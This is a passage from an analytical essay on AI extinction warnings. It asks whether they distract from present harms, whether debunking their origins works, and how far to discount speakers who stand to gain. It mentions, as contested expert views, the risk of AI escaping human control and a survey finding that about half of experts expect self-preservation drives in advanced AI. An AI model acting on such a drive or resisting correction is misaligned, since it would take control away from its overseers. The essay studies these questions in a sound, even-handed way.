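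Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and a proposal that matches a lobbying request doesn't prove that the request caused it. Officials could see for themselves that the standards were late. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised “grace period”*, the chief executives had asked for the pause to cover general-purpose models too. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the public register of AI systems, but the Commission proposed only to remove the duty to register systems that companies had judged not to be high-risk after all. The final law kept that duty but reduced the information companies must supply.

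The EU was also loosening many other rules. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, covering subjects such as farming, chemicals, cars and defence. Fear of AI isn't needed to explain why the EU loosened rules for farmers. The same drive for competitiveness, together with the missing standards, explains the delay to the AI Act better than extinction warnings do.

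A supporter of the hypothesis might still argue that the warnings had an indirect effect. *Nature*'s editors thought doomsday talk encouraged nations to race, and the fear of losing a race helped to justify the delay. That is possible, but Europe has worried about falling behind American technology firms for decades. Evidence for the indirect effect would be minutes or interviews in which officials said that warnings about powerful AI had convinced them to loosen the rules on hiring and credit. Kayser-Bril's charge that Ursula von der Leyen first repeated the extinction warning and then weakened the Act needs the same kind of evidence.

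How much the EU softened the Act is also debatable. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU mainly gained time. But the delay matters to someone whom a biased system rejects for a job in 2027.

### New laws on present harms

The amendment also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to make such material and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making it. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on "nudification" to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the ban took effect on 2 December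 2026.

American legislators acted on present harms in the same period:

- In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes.
- In May 2025, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.
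- In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy.
- In October 2025, California required companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts.

These laws rule out the strongest form of the distraction hypothesis, that talk of extinction stops lawmakers from dealing with anything else. They don't show how many laws there would have been without such talk. Most of them concern sexual images, children and mental health, which easily attract public sympathy. The EU postponed its rules on hiring and credit, where the victims may never learn that an AI system treated them unfairly. If anything is drawing attention away from algorithmic bias, it may be other present harms that make more striking news.

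### What a proven distraction would mean

Suppose better research showed that extinction warnings had led a government to move £10 million from studying biased hiring software to studying loss of control over AI. The warnings would have harmed job applicants, and that would be a reason to change how people give such warnings or to protect the budget for work on bias.

If extinction warnings led a government to move funding away from research on present harms, that would not be a reason to think the extinction claim is false. AI's ability to escape human control does not depend on how a government divides its research budget. The shift in funding also wouldn't show that the government chose badly, because that depends on how much each kind of research would achieve and how likely extinction is.

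Calling extinction warnings a "distraction" can suggest that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. A fire alarm that interrupts a meeting is a distraction if there is no fire, but few people would call it one if the building were burning. A critic who uses the word in this sense assumes that the risk is small, and needs a separate argument for that. Those who give the warnings can't use research on distraction to show that the risk is large either, because extinction would be no more likely if the warnings distracted nobody.

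## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer. When other countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry was quick to mention this history, according to *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) on the American Philosophical Association's blog. But who passed the first ban has no bearing on whether smoke harms people. Judging whether a claim is true by where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

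Critics of AI warnings often trace the fear of extinction to science fiction, wealthy donors or a Silicon Valley ideology. This is not always the genetic fallacy, because a belief's origin is sometimes a good reason to doubt it. If you learned that your doctor had chosen a diagnosis by tossing a coin, you would be right to stop trusting the diagnosis.

### Unreliable sources

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who supports a gun control policy only because a study showed that voters would reject her otherwise. It would be a fallacy to conclude from her motive that the policy is wrong, just as it would be a fallacy to conclude that it is right if she had supported it even though it greatly harmed her campaign.

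How someone formed a belief can still be evidence about whether it is true. A person with good eyesight who sees a cat on a mat in daylight is probably right. Using a belief's origin to show that it is *false* is much harder. A magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers, is unreliable, but it is right about half the time. To infer that a belief is false, a critic would have to show that it came from a source that is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare.

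The origin of a belief matters more when someone offers the belief itself as evidence. The 2023 statement on extinction comes close to this kind of argument: hundreds of experts are worried, and the best explanation is that they have noticed a real danger. A critic may fairly reply that ambition or peer pressure explains the worry better. If the critic is right, the argument fails, although AI may still be dangerous.

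### Two ways to defeat a reason

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways a reason for believing something can be defeated. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to stop relying on the evidence for it.

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, uses the example of an object that looks red, which is normally a good reason to think it is red. If you then learn that red lights are shining on it, you can no longer tell its colour by looking. The lights undercut your reason, but they don't show that the object is some other colour. If a friend who had seen it in daylight told you it was white, that would be a rebutting defeater.

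In the AI dispute, strong evidence that people could always correct very capable systems would rebut the extinction claim. Evidence that a researcher's job depended on sounding alarmed would undercut the researcher's word. An undercutting defeater affects only the evidence it applies to. If an object looked red under red lights, for example, the lighting no longer matters once you have seen the object in daylight.

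### How a debunking argument works

A debunking argument uses the origin of a belief as an undercutting defeater. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out its form:

1. **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why someone holds the belief.
2. **Epistemic premise:** that process does not track the truth.
3. **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

A process fails to track the truth if it would produce the same belief whatever the facts were. Kahane's example is a doting mother who would admire anything her son did.

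The causal premise requires the critic to show that the process behind a belief left no room for good reasons. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't cast doubt on relativity. Someone might also believe something for a bad reason at first and find good ones later. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease started Marx thinking, he might have gone on to find good reasons for his views.

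The philosopher Roger White doubts arguments that discredit a belief by pointing to its origin. In *You just believe that because* (2010), he gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen. That memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. So naming a belief's cause isn't enough to discredit it. A critic who says someone "just" believes something because of that cause has to show that the cause isn't also a good reason.

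White also doubts that learning what caused a belief matters much on its own, because the real worry is often disagreement. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact because he had studied at Oxford. At Harvard he would probably have rejected it. Perhaps the disagreement of equally able people at Harvard should have troubled him, rather than the origin of his belief. Similarly, a safety researcher who realises that they might have dismissed the risk of extinction if they had joined Meta has a reason to find out why people at Meta dismiss it.

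### The case against the extinction claim

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres produced the best-known genealogy of the fear of AI. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they also think the movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

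Torres tells the history in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a Truthdig article written before the paper came out. Transhumanists want to use technology to create improved "posthumans". One early transhumanist, Julian Huxley, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Extropians organised the movement in the late 1980s, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both involved. Yudkowsky founded the website LessWrong in 2009, and Rationalism grew up around it. Effective altruists applied similar methods to doing good. Some of them became longtermists, who went on to pioneer AI safety. In this account, people first hoped superintelligence would bring utopia, and then some began to fear it would kill everyone.

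Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, goes further and accuses the leaders and funders of effective altruism of setting out to make transhumanism respectable, partly by replacing its optimism about technology with concern for existential risk.

A critic can add to this history that people who doubt a field's common views may be less likely to join it. Kahane cites an example from philosophy, a thought experiment about an "experience machine" that gives people any pleasant experience they want. Most philosophers think the thought experiment refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of them become philosophers. The professional consensus is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

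The same thing could easily happen in AI safety. Suppose 1,000 students read the argument for extinction and 100 find it convincing. Fifty of the convinced students go into AI safety, along with 10 of the other 900. A survey of the field would then show that 83% of its researchers were convinced, although only 10% of the students who read the argument were.

The strongest debunking argument combines these points:

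1. Most people who are confident that AI threatens extinction took the idea from a small community whose members already expected superintelligence to decide humanity's future.
2. The community attracts people who find the idea plausible, and its donors pay them to work on it. Science fiction has also made the idea vivid since at least 1920, when Karel Čapek wrote a play in which robots wipe out humanity.
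3. All of this would have happened whether or not AI was dangerous.
4. So these people's confidence is unjustified, and their agreement with one another is poor evidence.

### Does the community explain the belief?

Torres's own account raises a problem for the first two steps, which make up the causal premise. Torres places Marc Andreessen in the same ideological family as Yudkowsky, and for a while Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList". But Andreessen thinks AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity, while Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. Their shared ideology therefore can't explain why only one of them fears extinction.

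It might explain why both expect AI to become extremely powerful. The genealogy therefore gives more reason to doubt this first premise of the argument for extinction than the second, that such systems would destroy humanity. Yudkowsky's change of mind is also hard to explain by ideology alone, since he was already a transhumanist when he wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI.

Selection has a different weakness. It can explain why most people in AI safety fear extinction without explaining why any one of them does, just as auditions explain why a choir is full of good singers but not how any of them learned to sing. Some may have joined because they had studied the argument carefully. Selection is a good reason to give the community's agreement little weight, but it isn't a reason to think that its members reasoned badly.

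The third step, the epistemic premise, is stronger in some cases than in others. A link to eugenics is disturbing, but statisticians still use the tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson developed partly to serve eugenics. Science fiction is a poor guide to the future because writers need drama, yet Leo Szilard read about atomic bombs in a novel before anyone could build one.

The genealogy is also more about values than predictions. Many longtermists think the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of trillions of future people. Kahane argues that debunking is most effective against intuitions about value, because people often have no further reasons to give for them. Debunking the longtermist intuition would weaken the case for putting extinction far above every other problem. But the intuition is not evidence about how AI will behave, and extinction by AI would kill eight billion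 living people however much future people matter.

The best support for the epistemic premise is Ahmed and colleagues' finding that the safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. If a respected member puts the chance of extinction at 50%, the figure can spread without anyone checking it. But scientists also take a great deal on trust, so a critic would need to show that nobody who stated or repeated the figure had good grounds for it.

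### Do people outside the community agree?

The causal premise looks much weaker because people outside this community have also taken extinction seriously. Decades before most of the movements in the acronym existed, Alan Turing expected machines to take control. Geoffrey Hinton, whose career was in mainstream computer science, said in 2023 that progress in language models had changed his mind about how soon AI might overtake people.

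The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate was 5%, is broader evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the mean answer to the same question was 16.2%, because a minority of the 1,321 people who answered it gave much higher figures.

Many people outside the community think there is a real chance of catastrophe, but most of them are far from Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Membership of the community may help explain the very high estimates, but it is a poor explanation of the claim that there is a real chance of extinction. The answers are not fully independent, since some of the researchers had probably read Bostrom or heard the same warnings as everyone else.

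Other outsiders give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience of AI research or engineering. Their answers tended to form two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and thought that future systems would have no goals of their own and that we could always turn them off. Others saw it as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

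| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% |

The two camps overlap. The first and third figures add up to 120%, so around a fifth of the experts must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the danger.

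Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The influence could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about safety.

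The survey had a response rate of about 10%, and most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship that paid for it. They were much less likely than academics to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale compared with 3.27. But all the averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. A group this small, drawn mostly from one fellowship, illustrates how selection can produce agreement.

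Kestin and Soares found a different relationship between familiarity and concern. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk on extinction at Harvard, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. They compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Before it, people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more or less worried. After it, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher probability of catastrophe, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

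A debunker might say that a good speaker can frighten people who know too little to object. A defender might say that newcomers had the most to learn, while experts had already taken the arguments into account. The data fit both explanations, and two people changing their minds is very little evidence about experts. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of the researchers had co-written the book.

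### Convictions and published arguments

Debunking can defeat a belief that rests only on conviction. If someone says only "I have a strong feeling that AI will kill us" and the feeling turns out to have come from a film, the belief has no support left.

Readers can, however, check the premises of a published argument without relying on its author. As Klement points out, whether an argument is sound depends on its logic and the truth of its premises, not on the politics or social class of the person making it.

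Kahane distinguishes whether someone's belief is justified from whether it could be. Someone who joined the community for its social life and picked up its opinions may have no good grounds for fearing extinction, though a reader who works through the published argument may find some.

The origin of a belief can still help in deciding how carefully to check it. Klement notes that a mathematician who accepted a proof under stress, or under pressure to publish, has less reason to be sure it is sound. The argument behind the extinction warnings is long and hard to test, so someone who wanted to believe it could miss a mistake at many points.

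The best reply on behalf of debunking is that the premises themselves rest on judgement calls. The earlier estimate of a 10% chance of extinction multiplied a 50% chance of extremely powerful AI by a 20% chance that it would destroy humanity. If a shared outlook had raised the second figure from 2% to 20%, the estimate should have been 1%, and checking the multiplication would not reveal the bias. Kahane argues similarly that in ethics, a principle built from debunked intuitions is no more trustworthy than the intuitions.

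This reply is a good reason not to borrow the 20% from people in the community, but it does not justify replacing the figure with zero or 2%. A reader who discards the number has to find another one, either by examining how AI systems behave or by asking other people, whose backgrounds also shaped their judgements. Breaking the judgement into smaller parts can help. Nobody can measure the chance that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, but researchers can test whether existing models accept correction, and sceptics can repeat the tests.

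### Debunking disbelief

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne considers when we may dismiss people who disagree with us as biased. The title is a reminder to apply the same test to our own side, as the symmetry principle also requires.

A debunking argument against disbelief in the extinction claim is easy to build, because the disbelief has causes that don't depend on whether AI is safe. People who think AI could kill everyone may be reluctant to spend their lives building it, so the profession will tend to fill up with people who don't think so, and their salaries give them a reason not to change their minds. Older researchers learned from years of failed promises to laugh at predictions of superintelligence, and films about killer robots made the danger seem childish.

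The causal premise is weaker here in one way, because it is hard to find one process that explains all the sceptics' views. They include investors, linguists, ethics scholars and engineers, who don't share a community, a set of donors or a favourite website. A critic would need several debunking arguments, each applying to only some of the sceptics.

In another respect, disbelief has worse origins than belief. Many of the experts in Field's survey had little or no familiarity with basic ideas in AI safety, so some of the sceptics among them had almost certainly not studied the arguments. However, people can consider an idea without knowing its technical name, and far more of the experts expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation than knew the term "instrumental convergence" well.

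The 2022 tournament also provides a little evidence about how accurate the doubters' judgement is. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's abilities, the superforecasters more so. One question isn't enough to show that either group is unreliable, and it doesn't bear directly on whether people could control such a system.

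Debunking is about equally effective against both sides. It works well against people who merely absorbed an opinion but poorly against those who can defend theirs. For example, a sceptic with a detailed argument that AI will remain easy to correct doesn't need to worry much about where the idea came from.

Someone who finds both sides' convictions equally suspect should not adopt either. In one of Pollock's examples, two equally reliable friends come in from outside, and one says that it is raining while the other says that it is sunny. If you have no other evidence, you should believe neither. Deciding what to do is a separate question. If two picnic sites seem equally good, you can pick one at random. A doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has should not pick a treatment at random if the wrong one would be worse than none. Similarly, a government that can't tell whether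 the extinction claim is true has to compare what it would lose by taking unnecessary precautions with what it would lose by ignoring a real danger.

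## How far to discount a speaker who gains

Most people rely partly on experts to judge the risk of extinction, and an expert's warning should usually count for less if the expert gains by giving it. Probability theory offers a way to work out how much less.

### A warning as evidence

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, to arguments that depend on who makes them. A listener treats the warning itself as a piece of evidence and asks how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is:

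posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what the listener believed before the warning, and the posterior odds are what the listener should believe after it.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert with nothing to gain would warn you with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. After a warning, your odds rise to 4 to 9, or about 31%.

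Now suppose the expert runs an AI company and would give the warning with probability 0.8 whether or not it is true, because it impresses investors. The likelihood ratio is 1, so your belief goes back to 10%. The expert's interest makes the warning uninformative, but it doesn't weaken any reasons you already had for believing 10%.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Your belief afterwards |
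|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| May or may not be biased | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Would warn equally readily either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% |
| Warns more readily about imaginary dangers | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5% |

The second row is probably the most realistic, since listeners seldom know whether an interest has affected what someone says. It assumes a 50% chance that the speaker is as reliable as the expert with no stake and a 50% chance that the speaker would always give the warning.

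A critic who wants to push your belief below 10% has to show that the speaker is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) discusses such "anti-reliable" sources. If a used-car dealer tells you that one car is better than another, you may conclude that it is worse. An AI company would be anti-reliable if it advertised imaginary dangers and hid real ones, perhaps because it feared lawsuits. That is possible, but a profit motive alone doesn't show it, because a company that profits from warnings might give them whether or not the danger is real.

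A listener who allows for systematic liars (anti-reliable sources) can also mistake an honest person for one, as Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) point out in *Formal models of source reliability*. If such liars are rare, people may form more accurate beliefs by ignoring the possibility that a speaker is one.

Listeners also judge speakers by what they say. In the second row of the table, you start with a 50% suspicion that the speaker would warn regardless of the facts. After the warning, your suspicion should rise to 79%, because you thought the danger unlikely and an unlikely claim is more likely to come from a biased speaker. Someone who started out thinking the danger had a 50% chance of being real should end up only 67% suspicious. So the two of you can reasonably disagree about the speaker after hearing the same warning, because you already disagreed about AI. A sceptic who distrusts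 a speaker for this reason can't count that distrust as a further reason to doubt the danger.

Suppose a retired professor with no stake in AI gives you the same warning as the company head whose word was worthless. If the professor is as reliable as the expert in the first row, your belief rises from 10% to 31%. The company head's profits are no reason to discount the professor's testimony, unless the professor is only repeating the company head.

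If both speakers had been reliable and reached their views independently, the likelihood ratios would multiply to 16 and your belief would rise to 64%. But many warnings about AI aren't independent.

Having no stake in AI isn't enough to make someone a good source. A person who knows nothing about AI might be just as likely to warn of a danger that wasn't real as of one that was. Angela Kane, who signed the 2023 statement, gains nothing obvious from AI, but her expertise is in disarmament. Her signature is better evidence about how governments should treat a grave risk than about how AI systems will behave.

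The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. An investor who would call AI safe in any case gives you no evidence that it is.

### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medical researchers have measured how a study's results vary with who funds it. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) and found that studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who got which treatment.

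In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined 600 influential trials. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). Both groups had industry money, so the comparison doesn't show how independent trials would have turned out. Siena and colleagues add that their results don't necessarily prove bias. A company might, for instance, mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

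Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, gets round this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs that had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker had sponsored the trial.

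Most of this difference came from publication bias, because trials favoring the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The difference also shrank after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. The published record could therefore mislead even if every trial in it was honest, and the same could happen if an AI company withheld unfavorable safety tests.

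Companies can also influence a trial before it starts. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, argues that "[f]unding is rarely just funding". Drug companies often design the trials they pay for, analyse the data and have ghostwriters draft the articles. This is another reason to treat a company's safety tests differently from a public warning by one of its scientists, who may have written the whole warning themselves.

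Analysts have to know exactly what a funder wants, as research on artificially sweetened drinks shows. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, examined 31 reviews of whether these drinks affect people's weight. Of the 22 reviews whose authors had financial ties to the food industry, 18 reached conclusions favourable to the drinks, compared with 1 of the other 9. (The original article misprinted the second figure as 4 of 9, and Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) fixed it in *Correction*.) The gap is partly due to counting "inconclusive" as favourable. The other four of the 22 reached unfavourable conclusions, and all four had funding from competitors, such as the sugar industry.

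The second study, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014), combined animal experiments on whether statins, a type of cholesterol drug, reduce artery disease. Surprisingly, the average benefit was larger in studies without industry money (1.99 on a standardised scale) than in studies with it (0.73). Krauth and colleagues suggest that companies may gain from low estimates at this stage, because they don't want to fund expensive human trials of a drug that then fails. But only three of the 63 studies were funded solely by industry, and papers with industry money were still more likely to *conclude* in the statin's favour.

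An AI company that wants to impress investors and reassure regulators has mixed interests, so someone who knows only that it wants to make money can't tell which of its statements to discount.

Public warnings about AI have more in common with opinion pieces than with trials. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020) found that opinion pieces by authors with financial ties were about 2.6 times as likely to recommend the product discussed as those by authors without such ties. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.91 (slightly less likely) to 7.55.

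### From a general rate to a single speaker

These studies are a good reason to look closely at any claim the speaker profits from, but they can't show that a particular claim is wrong. Suppose 50 out of 100 independent trials favour a type of drug. If sponsorship makes a favourable result 1.27 times as likely, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials will favour it. Even if bias explains the whole difference, 50 of those 64 results would have been favourable anyway, and a reader can't tell which ones from the sponsor's name. The reader has to examine the trial, for example by checking whether the company chose an unusually weak drug for comparison.

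AI forecasts have no comparable base rate. Oostrom could compare company trials with independent trials of the same drugs. A similar comparison of extinction warnings would require many past forecasts of catastrophe, some by people with a stake and some by people without, and a record of which came true. Human extinction hasn't happened, and no one would survive to check the forecasts if it did.

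Researchers could at least compare how well AI company employees and outsiders predict near-term events, such as when a model will pass a certain test. If employees regularly expected faster progress than occurred, that would be a reason to discount their predictions of very powerful AI, but a much weaker reason to discount their views on whether people could control it. Until someone collects such data, any precise discount for working at an AI company, including zero, is a guess.

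### Warnings that cost the speaker something

In medicine, the obvious fear is that a company will play down the harm its product does. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) gives an example from research on anaemia drugs for cancer patients. Of 34 laboratory studies by researchers without industry funding, 32 found that the drugs could trigger cell signals that might promote cancer. None of the ten researchers funded or employed by the manufacturers reported this.

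AI executives who say that their own technology could kill everyone appear to be speaking against their interest, which usually makes people more credible. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements that people would be unlikely to make unless they were true, such as an admission of a debt. Critics reply that the warnings are good for business, and there is some evidence that AI firms can gain from them. So people who disagree about what the executives gain will also disagree about whether their warnings deserve more weight or less.

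The case is clearer when someone gives something up to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he did so to be able to talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company. That makes it hard to explain his warnings as a service to his employer. But he was 75 and said it was time to retire anyway, so he probably gave up less by leaving than a mid-career researcher would have.

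A sacrifice is evidence that a speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong. In the invented example, suppose an expert with no stake is always sincere, and the 0.2 is the chance that such an expert would honestly come to fear a danger that wasn't real. If speaking out required a large sacrifice, that would discourage experts who didn't believe the warning, but not those who were honestly mistaken. The sacrifice could therefore raise the likelihood ratio from 1 back to 4, but raising it above 4 would require experts who make fewer mistakes.

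Reputation is also a gain, since people who resign on principle can win attention and admirers. This applies especially to someone who was unknown before resigning. Hinton already had a Turing Award and was one of the most respected people in the field, so he had less to gain and more to lose if his colleagues thought he was being foolish.

Little research exists on how much non-financial interests matter. The 2020 Cochrane review found only one study of them. In that study, medical guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening as guidelines without them, but the result was too uncertain to rule out chance.

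A critic could also raise this objection whatever Hinton did, by saying he wanted money if he stayed at Google and fame if he left. A critic who thinks he wanted fame needs evidence specific to him, such as a history of exaggerating for attention.

### "Big bang, low bar"

How much a speaker's motives should affect a decision also depends on the stakes. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. He co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk and so has a professional interest in the subject, but readers can check the principle for themselves.

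A simple version of the calculation is that a precaution is worth its cost if:

probability of disaster × share of the risk removed × loss from disaster > cost of the precaution

Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing £1 trillion. The precaution is worth paying for if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. If it removes only half the risk, the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

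The table uses the 0.1% threshold and the earlier likelihood ratios of 4 for a speaker with no stake and 1 for a speaker who would warn either way. As before, the figures are invented.

| Belief before the warning | After a warning from a speaker with no stake | After a warning from a speaker who would warn either way | Does the speaker's stake change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 10% | No, the precaution is worth it in both cases |
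| 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.05% | Yes |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% | No, it is not worth it in either case |

Asking who benefits therefore changes the decision only when the listener's belief is near the threshold. A minister who already puts the risk at 10% should pay for this precaution even if every company that warns of extinction does so for money.

Each precaution has a different threshold. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities is a much smaller burden than banning their development, which could also delay new medicines, so a person could consistently support the tests and oppose the ban. Price's principle is a good argument for investigating the danger, but it doesn't show which measures are worth taking, particularly if some might make things worse.

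### The burden of proof

Price applies the principle to the 2023 *Nature* editorial, which dismissed "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks". Price argues that taking an unreal danger seriously would only waste effort, while ignoring a real one might kill everyone. People who want to dismiss the concern therefore have to be far more certain than those who want to keep examining it. Prosecutors bear a similar burden in criminal trials because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

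Price thinks *Nature* lacked the expertise to be that certain and calls its dismissiveness "little short of reckless". This criticism is persuasive against the editorial's headline, but less so if the editorial was only about priorities, since someone can want more work on present harms without being sure that extinction is impossible. The burden of proof also depends on what is being proposed. A government that wants emergency powers over AI should have to show that it needs them, because those powers could do great harm if the danger isn't real.

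Price thinks listeners should sometimes consider motives. People often attack the character of those who bring bad news, and good procedures filter out such criticism "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice". Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA manager replied, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart after launch, killing all seven crew.

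Looking at interests would have given a reason to distrust the reassurance here, because NASA wanted to launch and Thiokol wanted to please NASA. But the evidence that the seals were dangerous came from the engineers' data on how they behaved in the cold. The AI case is harder because nobody has comparable data on superintelligence.

### Pascal's mugging

If a big enough disaster justifies acting on a tiny probability, people could use that reasoning to demand almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In one version, a stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill a billion people if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but the stranger can keep making it bigger until even a tiny chance that it is true seems to outweigh losing your wallet.

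Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry, but answers that we have to consider the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". As a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. It is unclear what should count as a "flight" in AI, but the estimates of extinction risk are so much higher that this hardly matters. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38%, which is 38,000 times as high, and they had no obvious reason to promote AI companies.

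A critic can reply that a number isn't reliable just because it is large, and that forecasters have little practice with events of this kind. Price's second answer depends on people's estimates being roughly right. Someone with strong technical reasons to think the chance is one in a trillion could reject that answer, but would have to explain those reasons to everyone else.

The likelihood ratio also helps to explain why the mugger is unconvincing. A mugger who wants your wallet would make the threat whether or not it was true, so hearing it should not change your near-zero belief in magic powers. An AI executive's warning may be equally worthless as evidence, but people had reasons to worry about AI before the executive spoke, and whether those reasons are good does not depend on what the executive stands to gain.
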